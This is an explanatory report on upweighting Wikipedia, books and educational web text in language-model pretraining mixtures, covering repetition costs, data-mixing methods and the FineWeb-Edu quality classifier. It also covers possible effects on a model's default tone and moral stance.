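# Upweighting encyclopedic and educational text in pretraining data, and its effect on a model's tone and moral stance

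## What upweighting is and how it could change a model's values

Upweighting means giving a source or kind of text a larger share of a language model's training data than it has in the original collection. Developers mostly do this for Wikipedia, books and textbook-like pages, because the resulting models score better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Upweighting also determines which kind of prose the model is trained on most. That could plausibly affect the model's tone and the moral judgments in its output when the prompt doesn't specify either.

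### Pretraining and the mixture

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust it to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007. An epoch is one full pass over a source, and pretraining usually makes one or a few passes over the whole dataset (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

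The result is a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, since the web contains many lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and on people's preferences between answers.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values mean better predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

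A source's mixture weight is the share of all training tokens that comes from it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents a mixture as a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, where each weight is the probability of drawing the next piece of training text from that source. A common default is to weight sources in proportion to their size, so that every source gets the same number of epochs. Developers often give encyclopedic text more than its proportional weight.

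Good sources tend to be small, so extra weight soon means repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, state the relation, which in words is:

epochs of a source = (its mixture weight × total training tokens) / tokens in the source

In an invented example, a collection of 2,000 billion tokens contains 10 billion from an encyclopedia (0.5%) and 1,990 billion from the web. The developers plan to train a model on 1,000 billion tokens. With proportional weights, the model would train on half of the encyclopedia and half of the web text. If the developers raise the encyclopedia's weight to 3%, it supplies 30 billion tokens, so the model trains on every article three times (3 epochs). The web supplies the other 970 billion, a little under half an epoch, so more than half of the web text is never used.

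How often the encyclopedia repeats also depends on the total number of training tokens. At the same 3% weight, a run of 2,000 billion tokens would repeat it six times, while a pilot run of 100 billion tokens would cover less than a third of it. Zhou and colleagues found that this difference is a main reason mixtures that look best in small pilots turn out wrong at full size.

### Three ways to upweight

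Developers can upweight a source by repeating it, as in the example. They can also score web pages with an educational-value classifier, a small model that rates how useful a page is for teaching, and drop the pages with low scores. Or they can produce synthetic text by having a language model write new text in textbook style or rewrite existing pages that way.

Filtering changes the mixture even if the sampling weights stay the same. Suppose that 100 billion of the 1,990 billion web tokens in the example, about 5%, are tutorials and lessons. A filter that keeps all of these and discards nine tenths of the rest leaves 289 billion tokens, more than a third of them from tutorials and lessons. To supply 970 billion tokens from this pool, the developers would have to go through it more than three times. A strict filter therefore brings repetition back. Synthetic text is appealing partly because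 it enlarges the pool.

The usual benchmarks are MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from anatomy to US politics, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Penedo and colleagues trained some models on their whole web collection and others on FineWeb-Edu, the part of it that passed a classifier for educational value. The FineWeb-Edu models did clearly better on both tests, but neither test measures a model's tone or moral stance.

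### Default tone and moral stance

A model's default tone is the register it uses when the prompt does not ask for one. In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as an encyclopedia entry, a recipe, a forum post or a sermon. A model's moral stance is what its text presents as right, wrong or excusable, or leaves without judgement, when the prompt does not settle the matter.

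Both definitions turn on what the prompt leaves open, and there is a reason to look there. Suppose a model had learned its training mixture perfectly. Its continuation of a prompt would then depend on which source the prompt probably came from, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds of source A over source B = (weight of A / weight of B) × (probability of the prompt in A / probability of the prompt in B)

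Suppose forums make up 15% of the invented collection, thirty times the encyclopedia's share, and the words "Theft is" are ten times as frequent in the encyclopedia as in forums. The odds are then 3 to 1 that a text beginning with those words is a forum post. Raising the encyclopedia's share to 3%, which trims the forums to 14.6%, shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the encyclopedia, and the model's most likely continuation changes too. If a prompt is instead full of slang that is a thousand times as frequent in forums, the odds that it is a forum post drop from 30,000 to 1 to roughly 4,900 to 1, which would not noticeably change the continuation. Real models only approximate this ideal, but if reweighting changes their tone, the change should still show up in tests mostly on neutral prompts.

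So far, there is only indirect evidence on whether pretraining text still affects a model's morals after post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already have separate internal directions for the five values of moral foundations theory in psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and that post-training rearranged these directions but did not create them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searches the open training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that match the model's moral answers. Most of the matches came from pretraining text, but pretraining supplies most of the text there is to match, and a shared phrase does not show what caused an answer. Chen and colleagues expect narrow or biased data mixtures to complicate later safety training, but they offer this as reasoning, not as a result.

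### Four routes from the mixture to the model

Here are three invented texts about theft.

- A forum post: "second bike gone this month. whoever took it is scum and i hope they crash it"
- An encyclopedia entry: "Theft is the taking of another person's property without consent. Most legal systems treat it as a crime, with penalties that depend on the value of the goods."
- A school lesson: "Sam took a bicycle that was not his. This was wrong, because Ana needed it to get to work. What could Sam do to put things right?"

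A developer who gives the entry or the lesson more weight, at the expense of the post, changes several things at once.

**Topics.** The post is about losing a bicycle, the entry is about law and penalties, and the lesson is about making amends. Upweighting entries like this one gives a model more text about how states punish theft and less about what it is like to be robbed. Penedo and colleagues compared samples of FineWeb-Edu and its parent collection, and found that the classifier had enlarged the clusters on education and on history, culture and politics, and had shrunk those on business and law, entertainment and travel. They also found that the parent collection associated religion words with dating ("christian dating"), while the associations in FineWeb-Edu looked more like those of history and health lessons, such as "man" with "king".

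Texts on the same topic can still differ in register. The post is in the first person and insults someone, the entry addresses nobody, and the lesson explains and then asks the reader a question. Penedo and colleagues' perplexity figures show that upweighting changes which register a model predicts better. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better, while the model trained on the unfiltered collection predicted Reddit, 4chan and Twitter better. These figures measure how well each model predicts text that someone else wrote, not which register it uses when it generates its own.

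For *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted a large English web collection by register and trained small models on one register or on a blend. The collection had about 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites, 416 billion of opinion (which includes reviews and sermons), 314 billion of forum discussion and 100 billion of how-to text. The blends with the best test scores contained how-to text, description and opinion, and adding forum discussion lowered the scores. So a developer who chooses data by test scores may well end up with more sermons and product reviews as well as more calm, encyclopedic text. Myntti and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but not their tone or values.

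Volunteer editors write encyclopedia entries and teachers write lessons, so upweighting these texts favors a narrower group of writers than the people who post online. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Opinion pieces that used a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 percentage points lower, with topic and length held constant.

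The same pattern is starker for dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, against about 0.03% in a sample of the parent collection. Both figures come from an automatic detector, and native speakers who checked its finds in another corpus confirmed fewer than half of them, so the ratio is more useful than the percentages themselves. The link to moral stance is an inference. People who have been poor, or who have had bad dealings with the police, may judge a theft differently from the average encyclopedia editor, and a model trained on less of their writing has less chance to learn their judgement.

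**Explicit moral claims.** The lesson calls the theft wrong and gives a reason, the post condemns the thief without an argument, and the entry reports what legal systems do. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for German texts, defining a passage as moralizing when it invokes a moral value to support a demand or a judgement. One passage that moralizes attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty and calls for politicians to answer for it. A passage that describes researchers collecting data on child poverty does not moralize.

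In practice, the routes occur together. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that quality filters often exclude both communities and topics. An ablation is an experiment that trains otherwise identical models and changes one ingredient. If that ingredient is "more Wikipedia", the ablation cannot separate the routes, because topic, register, authors and moral claims all change with it. Rewriting the same pages in several registers would come closer to separating them, since topic and content would stay roughly fixed.

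### Less hostile, more moralizing or more detached

Upweighting encyclopedic and educational text could change a model's writing in at least three ways, which don't necessarily occur together. The writing may become less hostile, with fewer insults and threats. It may contain more explicit moral lessons. Or it may describe moral matters with more detachment, without passing judgement. The table shows the direction of change one would expect from each invented text. These are guesses based on the wording, not measurements.

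| Kind of text with more weight | Hostility | Explicit moral lessons | Detached description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | more | little change | less |
| Encyclopedia entry | less | fewer | more |
| School lesson | less | more | less |

Training on more encyclopedia entries should make a model discuss theft more politely but also make it less inclined to call theft wrong. A lesson that condemns theft should make the model more inclined to call it wrong, yet both kinds of text count as educational and would probably pass an educational-value classifier.

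Even the drop in hostility is less certain than it sounds. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) trained a filter to recognise Wikipedia-like text and applied it to web text that mentions named people. The filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that word lists or toxicity detectors had flagged as harmful (90.5% in the paper's table, 93.5% in its text). Flagged sentences were therefore somewhat more likely to be kept than sentences in general. This is partly because the flags also catch sentences that aren't hostile. "Slave" was among the most frequent matches on one of the word lists, and any history of slavery contains the word. Even so, selecting text that resembled Wikipedia did not screen out hostile text.

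Distinguishing moral lessons from detached description is even harder, since both use moral vocabulary. Becker and colleagues collected 11,503 short passages that contain at least one word from a dictionary of moral terms. In the training and development portions, annotators judged 18% of the passages to be moralizing, and the rest only mentioned moral matters. In the test portion, where experts rechecked the passages first labelled neutral, the share was 45%. The Wikipedia passages in the corpus come from editors' discussions rather than articles, so none of these figures describes encyclopedic prose. They do rule out the simplest measurement, counting words like "wrong", "fair" and "guilt" in a model's output, because it would give similar scores to the lesson about Sam and a neutral article on the ethics of property.

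## How many times to repeat Wikipedia and books

The oldest way to upweight Wikipedia and books is to repeat them. The developers of early large models usually chose two or three passes, by judgement. Later experiments suggest that four or five passes do little harm. With that many passes, Wikipedia could supply a few percent of the mixture when models trained on a few hundred billion tokens, but it can supply almost none of a run of many trillions.

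### The mixtures of GPT-3, The Pile and LLaMA

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). The researchers sampled more often from the sources they considered better, and accepted a small amount of overfitting in return. Overfitting means learning the wording of the training text so closely that predictions on new text suffer.

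Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) followed GPT-3's example in *The Pile*, a public collection of 22 mostly English sources. They valued Wikipedia for its clean text, range of subjects and expository prose, so register was part of its appeal from early on. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) also repeated Wikipedia and books when they trained Meta's first LLaMA models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens.

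| Mixture | Source | Size | Weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | English Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | Books1 | 12 billion tokens | 8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | Books2 | 55 billion tokens | 8% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 | WebText2 (pages found through links) | 19 billion tokens | 22% | 2.9 |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion tokens | 60% | 0.44 |
| The Pile | English Wikipedia | 6.4 GiB | 1.5% | 3.0 |
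| The Pile | Books3 | 101 GiB | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| The Pile | Project Gutenberg (books before 1919) | 10.9 GiB | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| The Pile | Common Crawl, filtered | 227 GiB | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA | Wikipedia in 20 languages | 83 GB | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| LLaMA | Books | 85 GB | 4.5% | 2.23 |
| LLaMA | Common Crawl, filtered | 3.3 TB | 67% | 1.10 |
| LLaMA | C4 (another cleaned crawl) | 783 GB | 15% | 1.06 |

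The Pile's weights are shares of bytes, and its epochs count the passes over each source during one pass over the whole collection. The epochs for GPT-3 and LLaMA count the passes over each source during a full training run.

The epoch counts in the GPT-3 paper don't quite match its sampling weights. Multiplying each weight by the 300 billion training tokens and dividing by the size of the source gives 3.0 epochs for Wikipedia and 3.5 for WebText2, but the paper lists 3.4 and 2.9. Rounding could explain the Wikipedia gap, since a weight of "3%" may be anything from 2.5% to 3.5% and the size is rounded just as coarsely. The WebText2 figures, however, give at least 3.3 epochs even after allowing for rounding, so either at least one of them is wrong or the sampling didn't follow the weights exactly.

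A source with a high weight is upweighted only if that weight exceeds its share of the available tokens. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's five sources, so a weight of 3% multiplied its share by five. WebText2's share grew by a slightly larger factor, from 3.8% to 22%. Books2, the larger of the two book collections, fell from 11% to 8%, so the combined share of books rose only from 13% to 16%.

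In the Pile, Gao and colleagues gave Wikipedia more passes than any other source, yet it still made up only 1.5% of the bytes. Books3 got 1.5 passes, which is about the average for the collection, so its share hardly changed. The Pile also gave extra weight to some very informal writing, with two passes each for chat logs from Ubuntu support channels and comments from Hacker News, a technology forum.

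None of these weights came with a test of what Wikipedia or books contributed. Touvron and colleagues' largest model trailed two competitors on MMLU by a few points. They suggest this may be because it trained on only 177 GB of books and academic papers, while the competitors trained on up to 2 TB of books.

### What repetition costs

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, directly measured how much repeating data harms a model. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for up to 1,500 epochs. They scored each model by its loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss is also better.

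Repeating training data a few times did little harm. One 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size trained for four epochs on 44 billion of those tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. A smaller model's performance on 19 language tasks also did not drop significantly when it trained on the same data for up to about four epochs.

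From these runs they derived an exchange rate between repeated and fresh text. They assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what the text still has to offer, so that every pass is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R / R\*))

- U is the number of distinct tokens in the text.
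- R is the number of repeats after the first pass, which is the number of epochs minus one.
- R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. The fit put it at 15.39.
- D′ is the effective amount of data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much.

For four epochs, R is 3:

D′ = U × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3 / 15.39))] = 3.73 U

Four passes are worth 3.73 passes over fresh text. For 40 passes, R is 39, and the same calculation gives 15.2 passes over fresh text. If the law held for Wikipedia on its own, reading its 3 billion tokens four times, or 12 billion tokens in total, would be worth about 11 billion fresh tokens. Reading them forty times, or 120 billion in total, would be worth about 46 billion. The fourth pass has 85% of the value of the first, and the fortieth has about 8%. The total never exceeds 16.4 passes over fresh text, however many times the data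 is repeated.

The figure for 40 epochs probably overstates the benefit of repetition. In the formula, the value of a repeat can approach zero but never become negative, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs from the fit when extra repetition had visibly done harm. They also report that the formula badly underestimates the final loss of models that got worse partway through training, such as some trained for 44 epochs.

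These experiments also differ from upweighting because they repeated the whole training set, while a developer who upweights Wikipedia repeats one small source within a much larger mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2022), who found that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Repeating a small source many times can therefore do harm out of proportion to its size.

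Zhou and colleagues tested a case much closer to the developer's problem. They mixed FineWeb web text, which never repeated, with 117 million tokens from Wikipedia articles rated "Good" or "Featured" by the site's editors. They varied the shares in steps of 5 percentage points for models of five sizes. In the longest runs, of about 3.7 billion tokens, the two largest models (757 million and 1.17 billion parameters) did best with about five passes over the Wikipedia articles, while the smallest (30 million parameters) did best with about 24. No single number of epochs is therefore safe for every model, but for models closer to practical size the best number is near the four that Muennighoff and colleagues found.

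For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, five passes over the Wikipedia text meant a mixture of 15% Wikipedia and 85% web text, and a 20% share of Wikipedia did about as well. Zhou and colleagues scored each mixture by the model's loss on other Wikipedia articles of the same kind, with no web text in the test, yet the best mixture was still mostly web text.

A pilot run with a sixteenth of the tokens gave the opposite result. Wikipedia alone did best, because about two passes through its articles were enough to fill the shorter run. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking the Wikipedia set by the same factor as the run, so that the pilot repeated each remaining article as often as the full run would. The mixture chosen from the pilot was then within 10 percentage points of the best one. The models were small, most settings were run only once, and Zhou and colleagues did not check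 whether the models that predict Wikipedia text best also do best on benchmarks.

### Extra weight at the end of training

A developer can also increase the share of good sources near the end of training. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Their ordinary mixture was 71% web text, 22% code and 7% "domain specific" data, meaning small, carefully processed sources such as Wikipedia. For the last 200 billion tokens, they dropped the larger and less filtered web datasets and changed the mixture to 35% domain-specific data, 35% code and 30% better-filtered web text.

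Compared with a model that kept the ordinary mixture throughout, the score on MMLU rose by 6.90 points and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.26. Blakeney and colleagues then varied how early the switch happened:

| Share of training on the new mixture | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.69 | 14.71 | 35.37 |
| Last 5% | 40.20 | 16.98 | 37.63 |
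| Last 10% | 43.19 | 20.47 | 38.46 |
| Last 20% | 42.59 | 22.97 | 39.32 |
| Last 30% | 41.78 | 24.56 | 38.89 |

Math scores kept improving with a longer final phase, but MMLU peaked when that phase was 10% of training, and the overall average peaked at 20%. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that the new mixture is best used in the last 10 to 20% of training, and that using it from the start would not give a better general model. They extrapolated the second claim from the dip at 30%, since they didn't train a model on the new mixture throughout. They also acknowledge that some other mixture might do as well over a full run.

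The gains did not depend on heavy repetition. The ordinary mixture would have covered half of the domain-specific data over the whole run, which implies a pool of about 143 billion tokens. With the switch 80% of the way through the run, the model read about 57 billion domain-specific tokens before it and 70 billion after it, which is slightly less than one pass in total. Late upweighting roughly doubled the exposure to these sources and put more than half of it in the last fifth of the run.

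Another experiment by Blakeney and colleagues counts against crediting Wikipedia for the better MMLU score. They repeated the 10% version without the mathematical datasets and kept the other proportions the same. MMLU fell to 29.71, well below the 35.69 of the model with no upweighting, and reading comprehension fell too. So the remaining domain-specific sources and the extra code were not enough to produce the gain.

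The test suite covers knowledge, reasoning, language, reading and programming, but not tone. The last text a base model is trained on might have an outsized effect on its default tone. Researchers could use this design to test that with fairly little compute, by finishing one partly trained model on several mixtures and comparing how the resulting models write.

### Mixtures chosen by an algorithm

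The method that Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DoReMi* learns from data how much weight to give each source of text. It didn't consistently raise the share of encyclopedias and books, which it should have done if they were simply the most valuable text per token.

DoReMi trains a small reference model on an existing mixture, then trains a second small model and compares their losses on each source during training. Whenever the second model's loss on a source is far above the reference model's, that source gets more weight, because the gap indicates text that a model of this size can learn but hasn't learned yet. DoReMi then averages the weights over the second run, without using any benchmark scores, and the result becomes the mixture for a much larger model.

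When applied to The Pile using 280-million-parameter models, the procedure raised the share of filtered Common Crawl from 11% to 61%. Wikipedia fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, Books3 from 6.8% to 2.2% and Project Gutenberg from 2.0% to 0.7%. Academic papers fell to nearly zero, while YouTube subtitles rose from 0.4% to 5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this mix scored 6.5 points higher on average over five tasks than one trained on the default mix. It also scored higher on question sets derived from Wikipedia, although it was trained on less Wikipedia text.

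Xie and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs few examples of text that is very easy to predict, and gains little from more examples of text that is close to random. They suggest that patterns learned from the sources in between carry over to the rest, so giving these sources more weight can improve predictions everywhere. The large model did predict all 22 sources better, including those that had lost weight. This doesn't show that Wikipedia is poor training text, because The Pile may already have had enough of it.

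The exact weights also deserve some caution. Xie and colleagues start from a Wikipedia share of 9.2%, six times the share in Gao and colleagues' table. Xie and colleagues count tokens, while Gao and colleagues count bytes, and they note that the weights depend on the tokenizer. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the exact weight. When they increased the small model's size to 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to a different web source, OpenWebText2, so several mixtures may do about equally well.

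On the GLaM dataset, which Google also used for its PaLM models, DoReMi assigned 51% to filtered web pages, 22% to conversations, 17% to books, 5% to Wikipedia, 4% to forums and 2% to news. The weights other researchers had already tuned on benchmarks for this dataset were similar, with 27% conversations, 20% books and 6% Wikipedia. Books lost weight in The Pile but had a substantial share here, so neither raising nor lowering their share is a reliable rule. For tone, the share of conversations may be more interesting, since both methods gave them more than four times the weight of Wikipedia.

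Zhou and colleagues add that methods of this kind don't account for repetition. DoReMi learns its weights without tracking how often each source will repeat in the full run. Regression methods such as RegMix, which try to predict good mixtures from the results of smaller runs, also leave this out. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving these regressions the number of repeats as an extra input.

### Wikipedia in a run of 15 trillion tokens

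Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the largest LLaMA models. Brown and colleagues' count of 3 billion tokens for English Wikipedia is from 2020 and the encyclopedia has grown since, but it is good enough for a rough estimate. After four epochs, the share is

4 × 3 billion / 15,000 billion = 0.08%

If Wikipedia were twice as large, its share would still be only 0.16%. LLaMA's 20-language Wikipedia, an estimated 26 billion tokens based on its sampling weight and number of epochs, would reach about 0.7%.

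Raising English Wikipedia to 3% of the training text, its share in GPT-3, would take 150 passes. By the scaling law, those 450 billion tokens would help about as much as 49 billion fresh ones, assuming the repetition does no harm. Alternatively, the developer could save all four passes for the last 1% of the run, where Wikipedia would make up 8% of the text, but that final phase would be much shorter than any Blakeney and colleagues tried.

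Books offer more text than Wikipedia. If the 2 TB of books that Touvron and colleagues attribute to their competitors contained as many tokens per gigabyte as LLaMA's books, they would total roughly 670 billion tokens, and a single pass would supply more than 4% of the run. A developer with access to a collection of that size can still give books real weight without repeating them.

Most encyclopedic and educational prose must now come from the web. One pass over the 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites in Myntti and colleagues' collection would supply 4.6% of the 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as much as four passes over English Wikipedia. How the developer filters these pages therefore affects the model's register far more than whether Wikipedia is repeated three times or five.

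Developers were already using Wikipedia to select other pretraining data in 2023. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded Common Crawl pages that didn't look like references. Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the mixture, and the filtered Common Crawl text made up another 67%. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered by perplexity instead. They scored 178 billion tokens of web text with a language model trained on Wikipedia, then trained on the quarter it predicted best for almost two epochs, which improved results on their language tasks.

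In the odds formula of the previous section, a model's default tone depends on the combined weight of all text in a register, whatever its source. A model could therefore be trained on almost no Wikipedia and still sound like an encyclopedia, provided the filter keeps enough pages written like one. Its moral stance might still differ, because Wikipedia's editors must write neutrally, while a health site or a charity's information page can recommend and condemn in the same even tone. Replacing Wikipedia with such pages could leave a model just as polite but more likely to make moral judgments, although this is a conjecture based on the texts, not a measured effect on models.

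## Building a classifier for educational value

To find textbook-like pages on the web, developers often have a large language model grade a sample of pages for educational value, then train a small model to predict the grades. The small model takes little enough compute to run on every page. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Meta and Microsoft used forms of this method for Llama 3 and Phi-3 but released neither the classifiers nor the filtered text. Hugging Face made every step of its own version, FineWeb-Edu, public.

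### Grading a sample of pages

Penedo and colleagues took 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, grade each one from 0 to 5. The prompt asks how useful the page would be for teaching at school level, and the model adds up points:

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
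| 2 | Some material that bears on education, though it may be superficial, disorganized or mixed with other content |
| 3 | Suitable for teaching: coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula, though perhaps incomplete or with some extraneous material |
| 4 | Highly useful at grade-school level or below, like a textbook chapter or a tutorial with exercises, and with little irrelevant content |
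| 5 | Outstanding for teaching at that level: detailed reasoning, easy to follow, nothing non-educational or too complex |

The model then justifies its total in up to 100 words and states the score. Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that adding up points worked best. They focused the prompt on grade-school and middle-school material so that the model wouldn't favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

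Here is an invented page from a shop that sells bicycle locks:

> What is theft? Theft means taking something that belongs to someone else, without permission, and planning to keep it. If you borrow a friend's bike and bring it back, that is not theft. In most countries, the punishment depends on what the stolen thing was worth. Protect your bike with a SureLock, now 20% off!

Applied by hand, the prompt gives this page a 3:

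- It explains a basic legal idea, and the criterion tolerates advertising, so it earns the first point.
- Law is relevant to citizenship lessons, and a mix of teaching and selling is acceptable at this level too. That makes 2.
- The page defines a concept, contrasts it with borrowing and stays coherent. The advertisement counts as extraneous material, so the total rises to 3.
- It is too short to resemble a textbook chapter, has no exercises and ends with a sales pitch, so it doesn't earn a fourth point or a fifth.

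A stricter grader might withhold the third point because of the advertisement. Adding the sentence "Stealing is wrong because it hurts the owner" shouldn't change the score, since the criteria don't cover moral judgement. They don't cover politeness or factual accuracy either.

### From the sample to 1.3 trillion tokens

To extend the grades to all of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used an embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content. They froze this model, meaning that they left it unchanged, and trained only a linear formula on top of it:

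score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the numbers for the page, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the graded pages and used the other 50,000 to choose the best version. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips. The sample code on the model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, cuts off pages too long for the embedding model, so anyone who uses it unchanged scores a long page by its opening.

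Penedo and colleagues rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

Because of the rounding, the real cut is at about 2.5. Of the first 40 pages that Hugging Face displays from the dataset, 25 scored below 3 before rounding. These pages are sorted by web address, so they aren't a random sample, but they give some idea of what passes:

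| Page | Score before rounding |
|---|---|
| Museum introduction to Mexican American history | 4.06 |
| Guide to predicting a baby's sex with a "Chinese pregnancy calendar" | 3.13 |
| Abstract of an astronomy talk on gamma-ray bursts | 2.77 |
| Newspaper piece from 1990 that calls discrimination by sexual orientation unfair | 2.69 |
| Travel article about Croatia | 2.53 |

The newspaper piece argues for a moral position, so "educational" text in this sense includes moral argument as well as neutral explanation. The pregnancy calendar scored higher than the astronomy abstract, which is consistent with a prompt whose criteria include simple language but not accuracy.

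### The gains, and the reason for a cut at 3

Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and the model's margin above chance rose from 8 points to 12. After 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a model scored 33.6% on MMLU, about the same as after 350 billion tokens of unfiltered text.

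However, the tests suit the filter unusually well because exams like ARC cover the school subjects that the prompt selects for. The gains are real, but they don't show that the filtered text is better for every task.

Hugging Face reports that thresholds above 3 further raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the continuation that best fits a description of an everyday situation, and PIQA consists of practical questions about physical objects. The scores probably fell because models learn such things from stories, hobby pages and casual advice, which have little value in a classroom, though Penedo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

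A threshold of 2 kept 5.4 trillion tokens and did better than no filter but worse than a threshold of 3, which had the best average score. That average depends on the choice of tests. Five of the eight benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues list for their ablations (HellaSwag, PIQA, CommonsenseQA, SIQA and WinoGrande) concern everyday reasoning. A developer who cared mostly about exam questions would have had reason to filter more strictly, and would probably have ended up with a narrower range of registers.

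A stricter threshold also leaves less text to train on. A threshold of 4 would keep about 1% of the model card's test pages, which suggests roughly 150 billion tokens of FineWeb if those pages are of average length. Penedo and colleagues compared thresholds in runs of 28 billion tokens, which were too short to need any of that text twice. A run of 15 trillion tokens on that text alone would take about 100 passes. With a threshold of 3, four passes over the data would supply 5.2 trillion tokens, or 35% of such a run.

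### How often the classifier is wrong

The model card compares the classifier's scores with Llama's on 46,867 pages held out from training. With a cut at 3, the full table of scores reduces to four groups:

| | Classifier keeps | Classifier drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama gave 3 to 5 | 2,679 | 1,660 | 4,339 |
| Llama gave 0 to 2 | 834 | 41,694 | 42,528 |
| Total | 3,513 | 43,354 | 46,867 |

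Precision is the share of pages the classifier keeps that Llama would also keep. Recall is the share of pages Llama would keep that the classifier also keeps. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

- Precision = 2,679 / 3,513 = 76.3%
- Recall = 2,679 / 4,339 = 61.7%
- F1 = 2 × 0.763 × 0.617 / (0.763 + 0.617) = 68.2%

The classifier misses nearly 40% of the pages it should keep, and about 25% of the pages it keeps should have been filtered out.

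Penedo and colleagues report a higher F1 of 82%, which also appears in the model card. Neither source includes the calculation, but averaging the F1 scores for both classes gives nearly the same number. For the dropped pages, precision is 41,694 / 43,354 = 96.2% and recall is 41,694 / 42,528 = 98.0%, for an F1 of 97.1%. Averaging that with the 68.2% for kept pages gives 82.7%. This would round to 83%, but the paper also describes a slightly larger test set, which may account for the difference. If the reported F1 is this average, it is high largely because most web pages are easy to reject.

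Plain accuracy would be even less informative. The classifier agrees with Llama's decision on 94.7% of pages, but a filter that dropped every page would agree on 90.7%. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, reports this problem with two of its quality classifiers, which had high accuracy on one test set but correctly identified none of the high-quality pages.

Most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's errors are near the cutoff of 3. Of the 834 pages it wrongly kept, Llama had given 764 a grade of 2, so the filter lets in little that is plainly useless. Of the 1,660 pages it wrongly dropped, the classifier had given 1,589 a grade of 2. It kept 55% of the pages that Llama had graded 3, but 87% of those graded 4 or 5.

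The classifier is much less reliable at the top of the scale. Llama gave a 5 to 125 of the pages, while the classifier gave a 5 to only three. A cutoff of 4 would keep just 33% of the pages Llama graded 4 or 5, and 63% of the pages kept would be ones Llama graded that high. Hugging Face also warns that high scores may favor text that merely looks academic, and recommends a cutoff of 3.

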